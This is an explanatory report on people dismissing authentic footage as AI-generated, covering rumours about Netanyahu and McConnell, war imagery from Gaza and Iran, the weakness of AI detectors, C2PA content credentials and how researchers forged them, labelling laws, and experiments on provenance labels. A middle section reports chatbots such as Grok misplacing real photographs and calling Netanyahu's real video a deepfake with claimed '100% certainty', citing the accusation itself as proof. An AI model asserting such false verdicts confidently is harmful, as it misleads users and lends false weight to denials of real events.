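A survey gives somewhat better evidence about the rumour that the Sudanese commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was dead. Supporters of the army spread the rumour early in the war and dismissed recordings of him as AI-generated. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Dagalo since the rumour began. Mohamed reports that 52.6% believed the video was real, while 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. In a larger group of 557, a third said that news of his death had made them happy. We don't know whether these were the people who rejected the video, so we can't tell how much their wishes affected their judgment.

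### Netanyahu's proof-of-life videos

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He gave a press briefing on 12 March, and an X user posted a screenshot in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Chopra's *What's real anymore?* (2026). The original government recording shows five fingers and a passing shadow on his palm, as Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (2026) explains. Extra fingers were once a common flaw in synthetic images, and people who had learned to look for them rejected a real video on that basis, even though the best generators had largely stopped making the error by then.

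On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café, in which he held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. Doubters raised new objections, writing that his cup stayed full after a large sip, that his coffee should have spilled, and that the till displayed the year 2024. He posted another video the next day, and a third on 17 March with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. This count measures attention rather than belief, because it does not separate people spreading the rumour from people joking about it or refuting it.

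Evidence from outside the café video showed that it was real. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video to footage of the interior from September 2025. Hany Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. A team at Northwestern University got mixed results when it analysed the videos, so forensic software alone might not have been enough to decide the question. The team did establish that the date on the till was in 2026.

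Some suspicion was reasonable at first. A government at war has a motive to hide its leader's death, and fakes were already circulating, including a synthetic video of a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble and an apparently forged statement from his office. Both were reasons for a higher *f*, but they became much weaker once the café published its pictures, because a forger would then also have needed the café's help.

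### McConnell's hospital photograph

Senator Mitch McConnell, an 84-year-old Republican from Kentucky, went into hospital in June 2026 after a fall at home. On 12 July, amid rumours that he was critically ill, his office released a photograph of him sitting beside his wife, Elaine Chao, and holding a newspaper. Social media users quickly called it AI-generated or claimed that it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. The doubters included people on McConnell's own side of politics, such as the conservative activist Laura Loomer.

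As evidence against the photograph, an X user posted a sharp close-up of the newspaper, covered in meaningless letters. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, enlarged the photograph circulating on X and found only a blur, because an image of 713 by 660 pixels was too small to show crisp newsprint. An AI tool for "enhancing" images had invented the letters and had also turned the Texas A&M logo on a baseball player's helmet into a garbled New York Yankees one.

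The blurred page matched the layout of that day's Washington Post sports section, which is strong evidence against the 2023 theory. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no earlier copy of the photograph online. Matthew Stamm, a forensics researcher at Drexel University, analysed the pixels, and Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading, but neither found evidence of AI. Checks also found none of the markers that OpenAI's and Google's generators add to images, although a missing marker proves little.

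This evidence is good but less varied than in Netanyahu's case, because the only photograph of the scene came from McConnell's office. He returned to the Senate to vote on 14 September, looking noticeably more frail, according to the Associated Press's *McConnell returns to the Senate for the first time* (2026). His return disproved the worst rumours about his health but could not show that a photograph taken two months earlier was real.

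Fakes also made the real photograph harder to defend. A week after its release, users shared a second hospital picture with possible AI glitches and attributed it to McConnell's staff. Payne (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches*, found no evidence that the staff had released it. Anyone who believed the attribution would have had good reason to distrust the first picture too.

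### War footage from opposing sides

In the war between Israel and Hamas, people have used AI to dismiss evidence of suffering on both sides. In October 2023 Israel's official Twitter account posted a photograph of what it said was the burnt corpse of a baby killed by Hamas. A free online detector labelled the picture AI-generated, but Farid saw no sign of that, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*. (His finding concerned how the image was made. It could not confirm who the victim was or how they died.)

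In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others shared the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were synthetic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The investigator Tal Hagin traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating. The method resembles the false close-up of McConnell's newspaper, but the third leg was almost certainly added on purpose. In November 2026 Facebook users also presented a wholly synthetic picture of a film crew around a flooded tent as proof that the media were staging Palestinian suffering, according to Driver in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*.

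Users may also doubt that the person in a picture exists. Gizmodo interviewed Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Many users insisted that scammers had created him with AI, however much proof he posted. Donors have good reason to worry about scams, but someone in his position cannot easily rule out every possible fake.

In the Iran war, some people who dismissed images as AI-generated supported their claims with what looked like forensic analysis. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026, an X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of Erfan Kouchari's photographs of the victims and called the pictures "very likely all AI-generated images". Experts consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) thought the heatmaps were fabricated. Kouchari published what he labelled the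 original and edited versions side by side. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had captured the same scene seconds later from another position, which was better evidence that the pictures were real. Both men worked for the same wire service and Kouchari's outlet was close to the Iranian state, so a determined sceptic could still suspect them of working together.

A week later an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed that a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran celebrating Iran's new supreme leader was fabricated. The account had run a test for uneven image compression, but on a screenshot of an Instagram post that included the app's buttons. Screenshots add compression patterns, so the test could not show whether the original was fabricated. The thread still drew more than 600,000 views. Many other news organizations had photographed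 such crowds.

These disputes followed political lines more closely than the one over McConnell. Pro-Iran accounts rejected Netanyahu's video, while the accusation against the New York Times spread most widely among Iranians abroad. This fits the laboratory finding that people more often reject real images that conflict with their politics, but viral posts cannot show whether the same people would have accepted equally strong evidence from their own side. Distrust of Iranian news pictures was also sometimes reasonable. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledge in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* that synthetic images from a photo agency had fooled several newsrooms, including DW's own.

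### How detectors give false support

An AI detector estimates the likelihood that AI made an image, usually from patterns in the pixels. Low resolution, compression and unusual lighting can all mislead it, and photographs from war zones often have all three. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs of the Iran war. They also used AI to make a lightly edited copy of each photograph, with better lighting and a blurred background.

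| Detector | Authentic photographs called AI | Lightly edited copies called AI |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% |

The tools got 10 of their 75 verdicts on authentic photographs wrong (13.3%). Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools precisely, because a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of real images would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. A detector that avoids false alarms can also miss fakes. Sightengine made no mistakes with authentic photographs, but it caught only 5 of 15 copies that Blachez and colleagues had altered to change their meaning, while the detector AI or Not caught all 15.

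The results for lightly edited copies help explain the best-known false verdict, Hive's rating of Netanyahu's café video as 96.9% AI. Hive made no mistakes with the authentic photographs, but Blachez and colleagues think that a filter or light edit had blurred the video's background. Viewers may wrongly conclude that an event never happened even when a detector is right that software altered the video.

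Even an accurate detector can produce plenty of false evidence that real images are fake if users share only the verdicts they like. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of real images as AI-generated, and people run it on 1,000 authentic war photographs. It will clear 950 and flag 50. If users post only the flags, their followers will see 50 verdicts, all of them wrong. If half of the photographs embarrass one side and half embarrass the other, each side will have about 25 false verdicts to use against the other.

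Somebody who wants to discredit one particular video can also keep trying. They can use other detectors, or submit different frames, crops and compressed copies. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting at least one rises quickly:

| Attempts on one authentic video | Chance of at least one "AI" verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

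A shared AI-detection result is weaker evidence if the person sharing it ran the test repeatedly and chose which result to post. If a tool flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real videos, a flag from a single test multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 18. If the person ran the test 20 times and shared only a flagged result, the multiplier is about 1.6, because a real video would produce at least one flag 64% of the time and a fake almost always would. A viewer who sees only the screenshot cannot tell which multiplier applies.

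In practice, attempts are not fully independent because the same blur can fool several tools, so the real chances rise more slowly than in the table. But the audit by Blachez and colleagues suggests that the problem is serious. ScamAI alone flagged 6 of the 15 authentic photographs, so a user with access to all five tools could have found a false verdict for at least 6 of them. Tools also disagreed about the café video. One account shared a score of 78.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?*, while Chopra reports that other tools judged the video authentic.

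*We Now Require Expert Testimony to Believe a Photo*, by ethicore, reports that four detectors rated McConnell's photograph as real or unlikely to be AI-generated. People who wanted a different answer could still get one from a chatbot.

### How chatbots give false support

Many X users check pictures by asking Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. Grok replied that McConnell's picture was "the exact same one from his April 2023 recovery". News photographs from 2023 do show him in the same checked shirt, but he is wearing it under a suit jacket at the Capitol.

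Grok also called Netanyahu's café video a deepfake. NewsX reports that when a user questioned this, Grok replied that it was "100% sure". One of its reasons was that "the original post" described the video as advanced, unreleased AI. Grok had apparently treated the accusation that the video was fake as evidence that it was fake. Users could then cite Grok's reply as independent confirmation of the same unsupported claim.

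A chatbot can discredit a real picture without calling it synthetic, by giving the wrong place or time for it. In summer 2025 Grok told users that an AFP photograph of an emaciated girl in Gaza came from Yemen and was nearly seven years old. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report that people then accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Pro-Israel accounts made a similar claim about pictures of a two-year-old boy named Yazan, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Gaza hunger crisis*. Grok had also misattributed a picture of him, and DW used the metadata stored with the file to establish that it was taken in Gaza City on 23 July 2025.

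After a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, Gemini and Grok misidentified a real photograph of graves for the victims as a disaster scene from Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, and researchers used satellite imagery to confirm that it showed Minab. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes how Grok also misidentified a picture of the ruined school as Kabul in 2021, and how users cited its answer to accuse the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake. Trump did not dismiss evidence of American responsibility for the strike as "AI" until July, according to Zhang's (2026) *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*.

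No reliable figure exists for how often chatbots wrongly reject real footage. British fact-checkers at Full Fact identified 39 major chatbot errors in the first five months of a trial, but they chose questions about false claims already circulating. Some of the errors were also of the opposite kind, such as accepting a synthetic picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. NPR (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that one image did not show the war between Israel and Iran, but then attributed it to the wrong military operations.

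### How common the mistake is

Experts worry that viral cases reflect a wider loss of trust. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told AFP that the main problem is that people "see real news and they don't trust it anymore". Her view is an informed impression. Surveys of how often people doubt what they see cannot confirm it, because respondents can report wrongly doubting real items only if they later discovered the mistake.

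In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, most Americans were highly confident that they could identify AI-generated images and videos. The poll then tested them on two headshots from the photo library Adobe Stock and two made with Google's Nano Banana 2.0. Dozier (2026), in *Gen Z's Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You'd Expect*, writes that 80% of people aged 18 to 34 "could identify AI images only 50 percent of the time", which is about as often as guessing would be right. The figure concerns the synthetic headshots, so it does not show how often young people called the stock photographs AI.

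The best count of errors outside the laboratory comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users post pictures and videos and others judge whether AI made them. Some posters know the answer and give it to a moderating bot, which reveals it later. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, compared the forum's collective verdicts with the right answers for 285 such posts. The forum called 55 of 166 real items AI (33%) and missed 24 of 119 synthetic ones (20%). These rates give a signal detection *d′* of about 1.27 and *c* of about −0.20, close to the figures for individuals judging political images in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*.

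The forum also became more suspicious between May 2025 and April 2026. The odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month (*p* = 0.007), while its detection of synthetic items improved at a similar rate (*p* = 0.056). Overall accuracy did not clearly change, which fits users needing less evidence to call something AI. The shift points to general suspicion, since users were solving puzzles and mostly had no stake in the answer. However, they had come to look for AI, and posters may have chosen real pictures that looked fake, so people scrolling through an ordinary feed probably dismiss far fewer real items.

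When forum users explained their verdicts, about 70% of their reasoning concerned how an item looked or sounded, such as its lighting or anatomy. Only 4% involved tracing the item to its source, the kind of check that identified the photographs of Yazan and exposed the false close-up of McConnell's newspaper.

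## How content credentials work and where they fail

Tracing a picture to its source takes time, and few people who judge pictures online try to do it. Content credentials are signed records of a file's source, attached to the file so that software can check them in seconds. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A valid credential can be strong evidence that a camera made a recording. But hardly any genuine recordings have one so far. Platforms can also remove credentials, and researchers have forged them.

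### From the camera to the viewer

As C2PA explains it, the process has six steps:

1. A camera, or a program such as an image editor, records *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One assertion might be that a camera created it, and another that somebody edited it with an AI tool.
2. The device computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if the content changes.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a *private key*, a secret number that it keeps to itself. Anybody can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone who can use the private key can produce it. A *certificate* from a recognized authority identifies the product or company behind the key.
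4. The device attaches the signed package, called a *manifest*, to the file.
5. If somebody edits the file with compatible software, the software adds a new manifest and links the old one to it.
6. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on a trust list that C2PA maintains.

Edited files are harder to check than originals. A newspaper that crops a signed photograph usually publishes only the cropped version, so readers cannot recompute the hash of the full picture. They have to rely on the check that the newspaper's software made and recorded when it opened the original. If somebody crops the picture with incompatible software, the record has a gap, and the next signer of the file is responsible for any unrecorded changes.

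C2PA (2025) also recommends adding a timestamp from an outside service, which shows that the file existed by a certain time. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when its certificate expires. A phone that was offline during filming can add the timestamp later if the certificate is still valid.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust in a manifest on the signer's identity. A valid credential can therefore be worth little if the viewer has no reason to believe the signer.

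### Why watermarks cannot do the same job

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot that would discard a manifest. But Google's SynthID and similar watermarks mostly mark what AI has made. Finding one is good evidence that AI generated or edited the file. The more forgeries carry watermarks, the more strongly a missing one suggests that a file is authentic.

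Suppose a detector can find a watermark in a share *w* of forgeries and in no authentic recordings. Finding no watermark then multiplies the odds that a recording is authentic by 1/(1 − *w*). If half of all forgeries have a detectable watermark, its absence doubles the odds. But someone who forges a video to ruin a politician would probably choose a generator that adds no watermark, or remove the watermark afterwards. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), cites methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. For such forgeries *w* is close to zero, so a missing watermark is hardly evidence that a recording is authentic.

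Watermarks are more useful to an honest photographer when combined with credentials. A manifest can describe a file's history in detail but is easy to lose, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, while a watermark holds little information but can lead back to a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (hashes that tolerate small changes to a file). Only 20 gave high confidence in a file's history, and all 20 required a valid manifest whose hash matched the file.

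An authentic photograph may also acquire an AI watermark. Apple announced in September 2026 that an update later in the year would add SynthID to most edited images, depending on the edit, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). If somebody uses an AI tool to erase a passer-by from a real photograph of a riot, the watermark will correctly indicate that AI edited the picture. Someone who wants to dismiss the riot could present that watermark as proof that AI generated the picture. AI detectors caused similar confusion when Blachez and colleagues tested them on lightly edited war photographs.

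Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people have no access to watermark detectors, so a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. But Young and colleagues warn that attackers could use a public detector to test repeatedly whether they had removed or forged a watermark.

### A signed clip of a minister

Suppose a bystander films a minister taking an envelope of cash in a car park. The phone signs the clip, and the bystander uploads it to a social platform, which compresses it and discards the manifest. The clip spreads, and the minister says that AI made it. What people can still prove depends on which copy they have:

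| Who | What they have | What they can prove from it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | The platform's copy | Nothing about where the clip came from |
| Bystander | The signed original | That the phone signed this clip and nobody has changed it since |
| Journalist who receives the original | Both copies | The same, and that the platform's copy shows the same scene |
| Journalist who finds a watermark leading to the stored manifest | The platform's copy and the manifest | That the clip probably matches a signed recording, but not that the copy is unaltered |
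| Minister | The platform's copy | Nothing, because a missing manifest is normal |

Keeping the manifest would not have solved the platform's part of the problem, because compression changes a file's hash even if the picture looks the same (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). A viewer's software would report that the file had changed since the phone signed it, but not whether somebody had altered the scene or a server had compressed the file. The platform would have to check the original on arrival and sign its own compressed version.

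The bystander can still answer the denial by publishing the original. A valid signature is better evidence than a label like the one Erfan Kouchari put on the originals of his Tehran photographs.

Once the signed clip is public, the minister can no longer just say that AI made it. He has to argue that somebody broke into the phone, pointed it at a screen or staged the scene with an actor. Those methods are rarer than typing a prompt, so *f*, the chance of a forgery in the odds formula, falls. His claim is also specific enough for investigators to test by examining the phone or looking for other witnesses.

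If the clip is a deepfake, as the minister says, credentials help him much less. To prove it, he would need an AI generator's watermark or manifest, which a competent forger would have removed.

His allies could also use the system to discredit a real recording. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which somebody makes a trivial change to an authentic image with an AI tool, which then signs the result. The new credential correctly records that AI edited the picture, but a checking site that displays only "AI" would make the whole scene look synthetic. Young and colleagues recommend showing which area changed, along with a small copy of the original. Whoever added the third leg to the Gaza hospital photograph made a real image look synthetic in much the same way, but without credentials.

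### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature is evidence of where a file came from, but the scene in front of the camera may still be misleading. C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true, accurate or factual.

A camera will also sign a picture of a screen. A forger could generate a video, play it on a good display and film it with a phone that adds credentials. Sony's cameras can check whether the subject was three-dimensional, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Apple analyses data from its camera sensors for signs of fraud, but Sam Gregory of Witness notes that its technical paper does not specify whether the analysis looks for photographs of screens. Software developers raised the same objection to Apple's system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

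### Forged and failed credentials

In two recent cases, researchers got AI-generated material signed as if a camera had captured it. In one, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still showed the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

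The second case involved Google's Pixel phones, whose camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently gives. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published on 25 August 2026, Buchanan (2026) presented an AI-generated image with a valid credential identifying it as an unedited Pixel photograph. He had taken control of the phone's operating system and made its security chip sign a file that never came from the camera. This let him use the private key without extracting it. YouTube also labelled one of his videos "captured with a camera", though Google apparently removed the label the same day. Google can fix software flaws, but Buchanan argues that nobody can realistically repair the hardware weaknesses in phones that people already own.

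Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, also found weaknesses in the standard itself:

- Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is optional. C2PA made it so to protect privacy, because the check can involve contacting an outside server.
- Somebody can replace a file's timestamp without breaking the signature.
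- The standard lets devices leave some data outside the signature's protection. The Pixel 10 Pro left out the location, so the researchers could change it without their checking tool noticing.
- A signed image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. C2PA had answered some earlier criticisms in its 2025 paper by pointing out that timestamps can keep a manifest valid after its certificate expires, and that manifests can include proof that a certificate had not been revoked. These safeguards work only if signers add them and checking tools use them. C2PA also presents its certification programme as an assurance that products follow the rules, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies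 largely on what companies report about themselves and does not examine their code. They acknowledge that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, though version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

Most of these flaws help forgers pass off fakes as real, but they also help people who deny real recordings. After Buchanan's demonstration, a minister filmed on a Pixel could point to a known way of forging the phone's signatures, which is a better argument than saying that deepfakes exist. A genuine clip can also fail its check. If the bystander's certificate had expired, as the one in Arizona did, the minister could show the public an "invalid" result.

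### Witnesses who cannot come forward

The bystander may work for the minister and be afraid to publish the original. C2PA's core standard does not require a signer's name, and software can remove sensitive details from a manifest. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the signed footage to an organization, which removes information about the defender before using the footage as evidence. The World Privacy Forum warns that companies' products could override these protections in practice.

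Apple considered the existing approach risky for photographers in dangerous places because it can link a picture to a particular person or device. In September 2026 it introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) describes a mode in which the camera sensor signs the raw picture before the phone's operating system receives it. That should defeat an attack like Buchanan's, which relied on controlling the operating system. Apple's servers then check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result. Every finished image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from one phone. Apple can also revoke a fraudulent image without revealing who took it.

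Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity. He and his colleagues began building tools for signed footage about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real recordings from Syria as fake. The developers quoted by InfoQ object that photographers' anonymity depends on Apple's servers working as promised.

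Apple's system also gives better evidence of when a picture was taken. An ordinary timestamp shows only that a picture existed by a certain time, which would not have refuted the rumour that Mitch McConnell's hospital photograph dated from 2023. Apple's phones fetch a signed time from the company about every 15 minutes on average and include the latest one in the picture. They fetch another after the shot, which shows that the picture was taken between the two times.

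However, Apple's system is for photographs, so it would not have signed the clip of the minister. The bystander would also have had to switch on the special mode before the envelope changed hands.

### Who signs, keeps and shows credentials

By January 2026, manufacturers had released several devices with built-in C2PA credentials, including Google's Pixel 10, Leica's M11-P, Nikon's Z6 III and Canon's EOS R1. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, who need a paid licence. The service covers still images but not video. At launch, Apple's mode was unavailable in China, and iPhone owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them.

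Signed pictures are still extremely rare on the web. *C2PA content credentials* reports a survey by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news. By July 2026 the IPTC had examined 6,845 images and found manifests on 15 (0.22%). Eleven were on news sites, in countries from Chad to Nepal, and four were on the IPTC's own site. No camera maker had signed any of them. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other signer, so a credential on these sites was more likely to be attached to an AI-generated image than to a signed photograph. Two manifests failed the check, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the image had changed after signing, probably when a server compressed it.

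Japanese broadcasters cannot carry credentials in their broadcast signal, according to 小寺 (2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*. 小寺 also argues that C2PA's purpose is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real.

Platforms have mainly used credentials for their older purpose of identifying synthetic media. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that TikTok reads content credentials to label AI-generated posts automatically, and that Meta labels posts when it detects signals embedded by AI tools. These labels help viewers recognize a synthetic clip but do not help the bystander show that a real one is authentic. YouTube's "captured with a camera" label would help, though Buchanan showed that people can obtain it dishonestly.

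Platforms also remove credentials, usually as a side effect of compressing files. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that an image sent as a Facebook message loses its manifest by the time it is downloaded. He adds that a manifest can take up hundreds of kilobytes, which is expensive for a company that stores billions of pictures. His example covers only Facebook messages, so it does not show how often credentials disappear overall.

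### Labelling laws

Most of the new laws require companies to mark what AI makes:

| Date | Place | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | South Korea | AI providers must tell users when realistic voices, images or videos are AI-generated |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can detect it, and companies that use AI must label content that falsely looks authentic |
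| August 2026 | California | AI providers must add a hidden mark, offer a visible one and supply a free-standing way for the public to check |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking rule extends to AI systems that were on the market before August |
| January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras, phones and recorders must offer users the option of adding provenance data |

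*AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes the duties that began in August. AI providers who break the EU's marking rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Young and colleagues gave the California dates in January 2026, when legislators were still amending the law.

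The EU rules may make it easier to recognize fakes from law-abiding companies, but they do not give the bystander a way to show that a clip is real. The last two California rules could, because they would require a platform to keep the phone's credential where possible and tell viewers that a camera had captured the clip. Young and colleagues worry that platforms will also display older kinds of metadata, which anyone can edit, because the law does not clearly exclude them. They add that California's requirement that marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is not technically achievable.

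### What a missing credential implies

As more cameras add credentials, a missing credential becomes a reason to doubt a recording. Suppose a share *s* of genuine recordings has a credential and no forgery does. A genuine recording then lacks a credential with probability 1 − *s*, while a forgery always lacks one. A missing credential therefore multiplies the odds that a recording is authentic by 1 − *s*.

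The next table applies this to the earlier example of an authentic video of a senator taking a bribe, with *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. It gives the probability each viewer should assign to the senator having taken the bribe after seeing a video without a credential.

| Genuine recordings with credentials | Multiplier | Supporter | Undecided | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9% | 91% | 98.9% |
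| 5% | 0.95 | 9% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5% | 83% | 97.8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1% | 50% | 90% |

At today's levels of adoption, a missing credential should make almost no difference. At 90% adoption, an unsigned video of the bribe is as likely to be forged as real, so seeing it does not change what any viewer believes. A guilty senator would then have a simple and reasonable-sounding excuse for dismissing it. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of media without provenance as credentials spread, and warn that this could harm people who record human rights abuses without suitable equipment. C2PA does not want a two-tier system either, although its explainer's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe".

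The calculation assumes that forgers cannot obtain credentials. If a share *g* of forgeries has them, a valid credential multiplies the odds of authenticity by *s*/*g*, and a missing one multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *g*). With *s* at 90% and *g* at 1%, a valid credential multiplies the odds by 90. If attacks like Buchanan's became routine and *g* rose to 50%, a valid credential would multiply the odds by only 1.8, but a missing one would still divide them by 5. Real footage without credentials would remain suspect even though having credentials had become weak evidence of authenticity.

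Credentials' usefulness to a viewer depends on how many genuine recordings still have them when they reach her. If 90% of phones sign their videos but platforms strip nine out of ten credentials, only 9% of genuine videos arrive with one. Assuming fakes never carry valid credentials, a missing credential then multiplies the odds that a video is genuine by 0.91. Stripping protects unsigned recordings from suspicion, but it makes credentials nearly useless to people whose phones sign their videos.

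The share also varies with who made the recording. Witnesses with old phones, or with reasons to hide, will sign less often than professional photographers. If 90% of ordinary phone videos had credentials but only 10% of leaks from frightened employees did, the correct multiplier for such a leak without credentials would be 0.9. A politician who applied the 0.1 that fits ordinary videos would understate the odds that the leak was real by a factor of nine.

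## Experiments on whether provenance information changes judgments

A valid content credential can counter a denial only if viewers see it and believe it. The few experiments on provenance information mostly measure trust in ordinary news pictures. A visible record of origin has at best made people trust authentic media slightly more, and a record marked as faulty has made them trust it much less. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested whether a credential counters a politician's denial, or whether people accept one on a recording they would rather disbelieve.

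### Six steps from the camera to the viewer's judgment

Take the earlier example of a bystander whose phone signs a clip of a minister accepting an envelope of cash. The minister says that AI made the clip. For the credential to defeat his denial in the mind of an ordinary viewer, six things have to happen:

1. The copy that reaches her still has a credential, or a link to a stored one.
2. The platform displays it.
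3. She notices it.
4. She understands that it concerns where the clip came from.
5. She trusts the signature and whoever made it.
6. She accepts that the clip is real, even if she supports the minister.

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, the credential would work 53% of the time, and if each succeeded 70% of the time, it would work 12%.

The first two steps depend on companies. The IPTC's survey of images on the web showed that the first rarely happens at present. For the second, *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files with standard AI-provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of them. Those signals identified synthetic media, which platforms have mostly focused on, so the share would probably be lower for files with a camera's credential.

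If a journalist checks the credential and reports the result, a viewer can skip some of the steps but has to trust the journalist. Participants in Schiff and colleagues' second study similarly had to trust the fact-check that removed the politician's gain.

### Whether people notice the labels

Ide and colleagues interviewed 28 people as they looked at AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Thirteen of them were blind or had low vision. Five of the 15 sighted participants and none of the blind or low-vision participants interacted with a one-line platform label. YouTube's website put the label inside the expanded video description, which only one person from each group explored. Instagram's mobile app alternated its label with the post's location, and one participant said that after glancing at "New York" she would not look there again.

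Blind participants also could not hear their screen readers over the sound of a video, and Instagram's automatic image descriptions left out the fact that AI had made the images.

In interviews about labels for synthetic media, participants paid more attention to titles, descriptions and comments than to the platforms' own labels. Anybody can write a title or a comment, so people were relying on the information that is easiest to fake. A label showing that a camera recorded a clip would be just as easy to miss in the same places. Twenty-eight interviews cannot establish how common these problems are.

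### A photo credit under a real news picture

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, tested whether an ordinary photo credit stops people from mistaking a real photograph for an AI-generated one. They gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California, from the news site The Conversation. Some saw the original agency photograph, with or without its credit ("EPA-EFE/Caroline Brehman"). Others saw a closely matched image generated by DALL·E, with or without a label identifying it as AI-generated. Participants later answered a yes-or-no question about whether the image was AI-generated. The table gives the share who answered yes.

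| Image | Without a credit or label | With a credit or label |
|---|---|---|
| Agency photograph | 47.2% | 42.9% |
| AI-generated image | 45.8% | 51.6% |

Participants could not tell the two pictures apart without a credit or label (*d′* was almost exactly zero). When the correct origin was printed under each picture, *d′* rose only to about 0.22.

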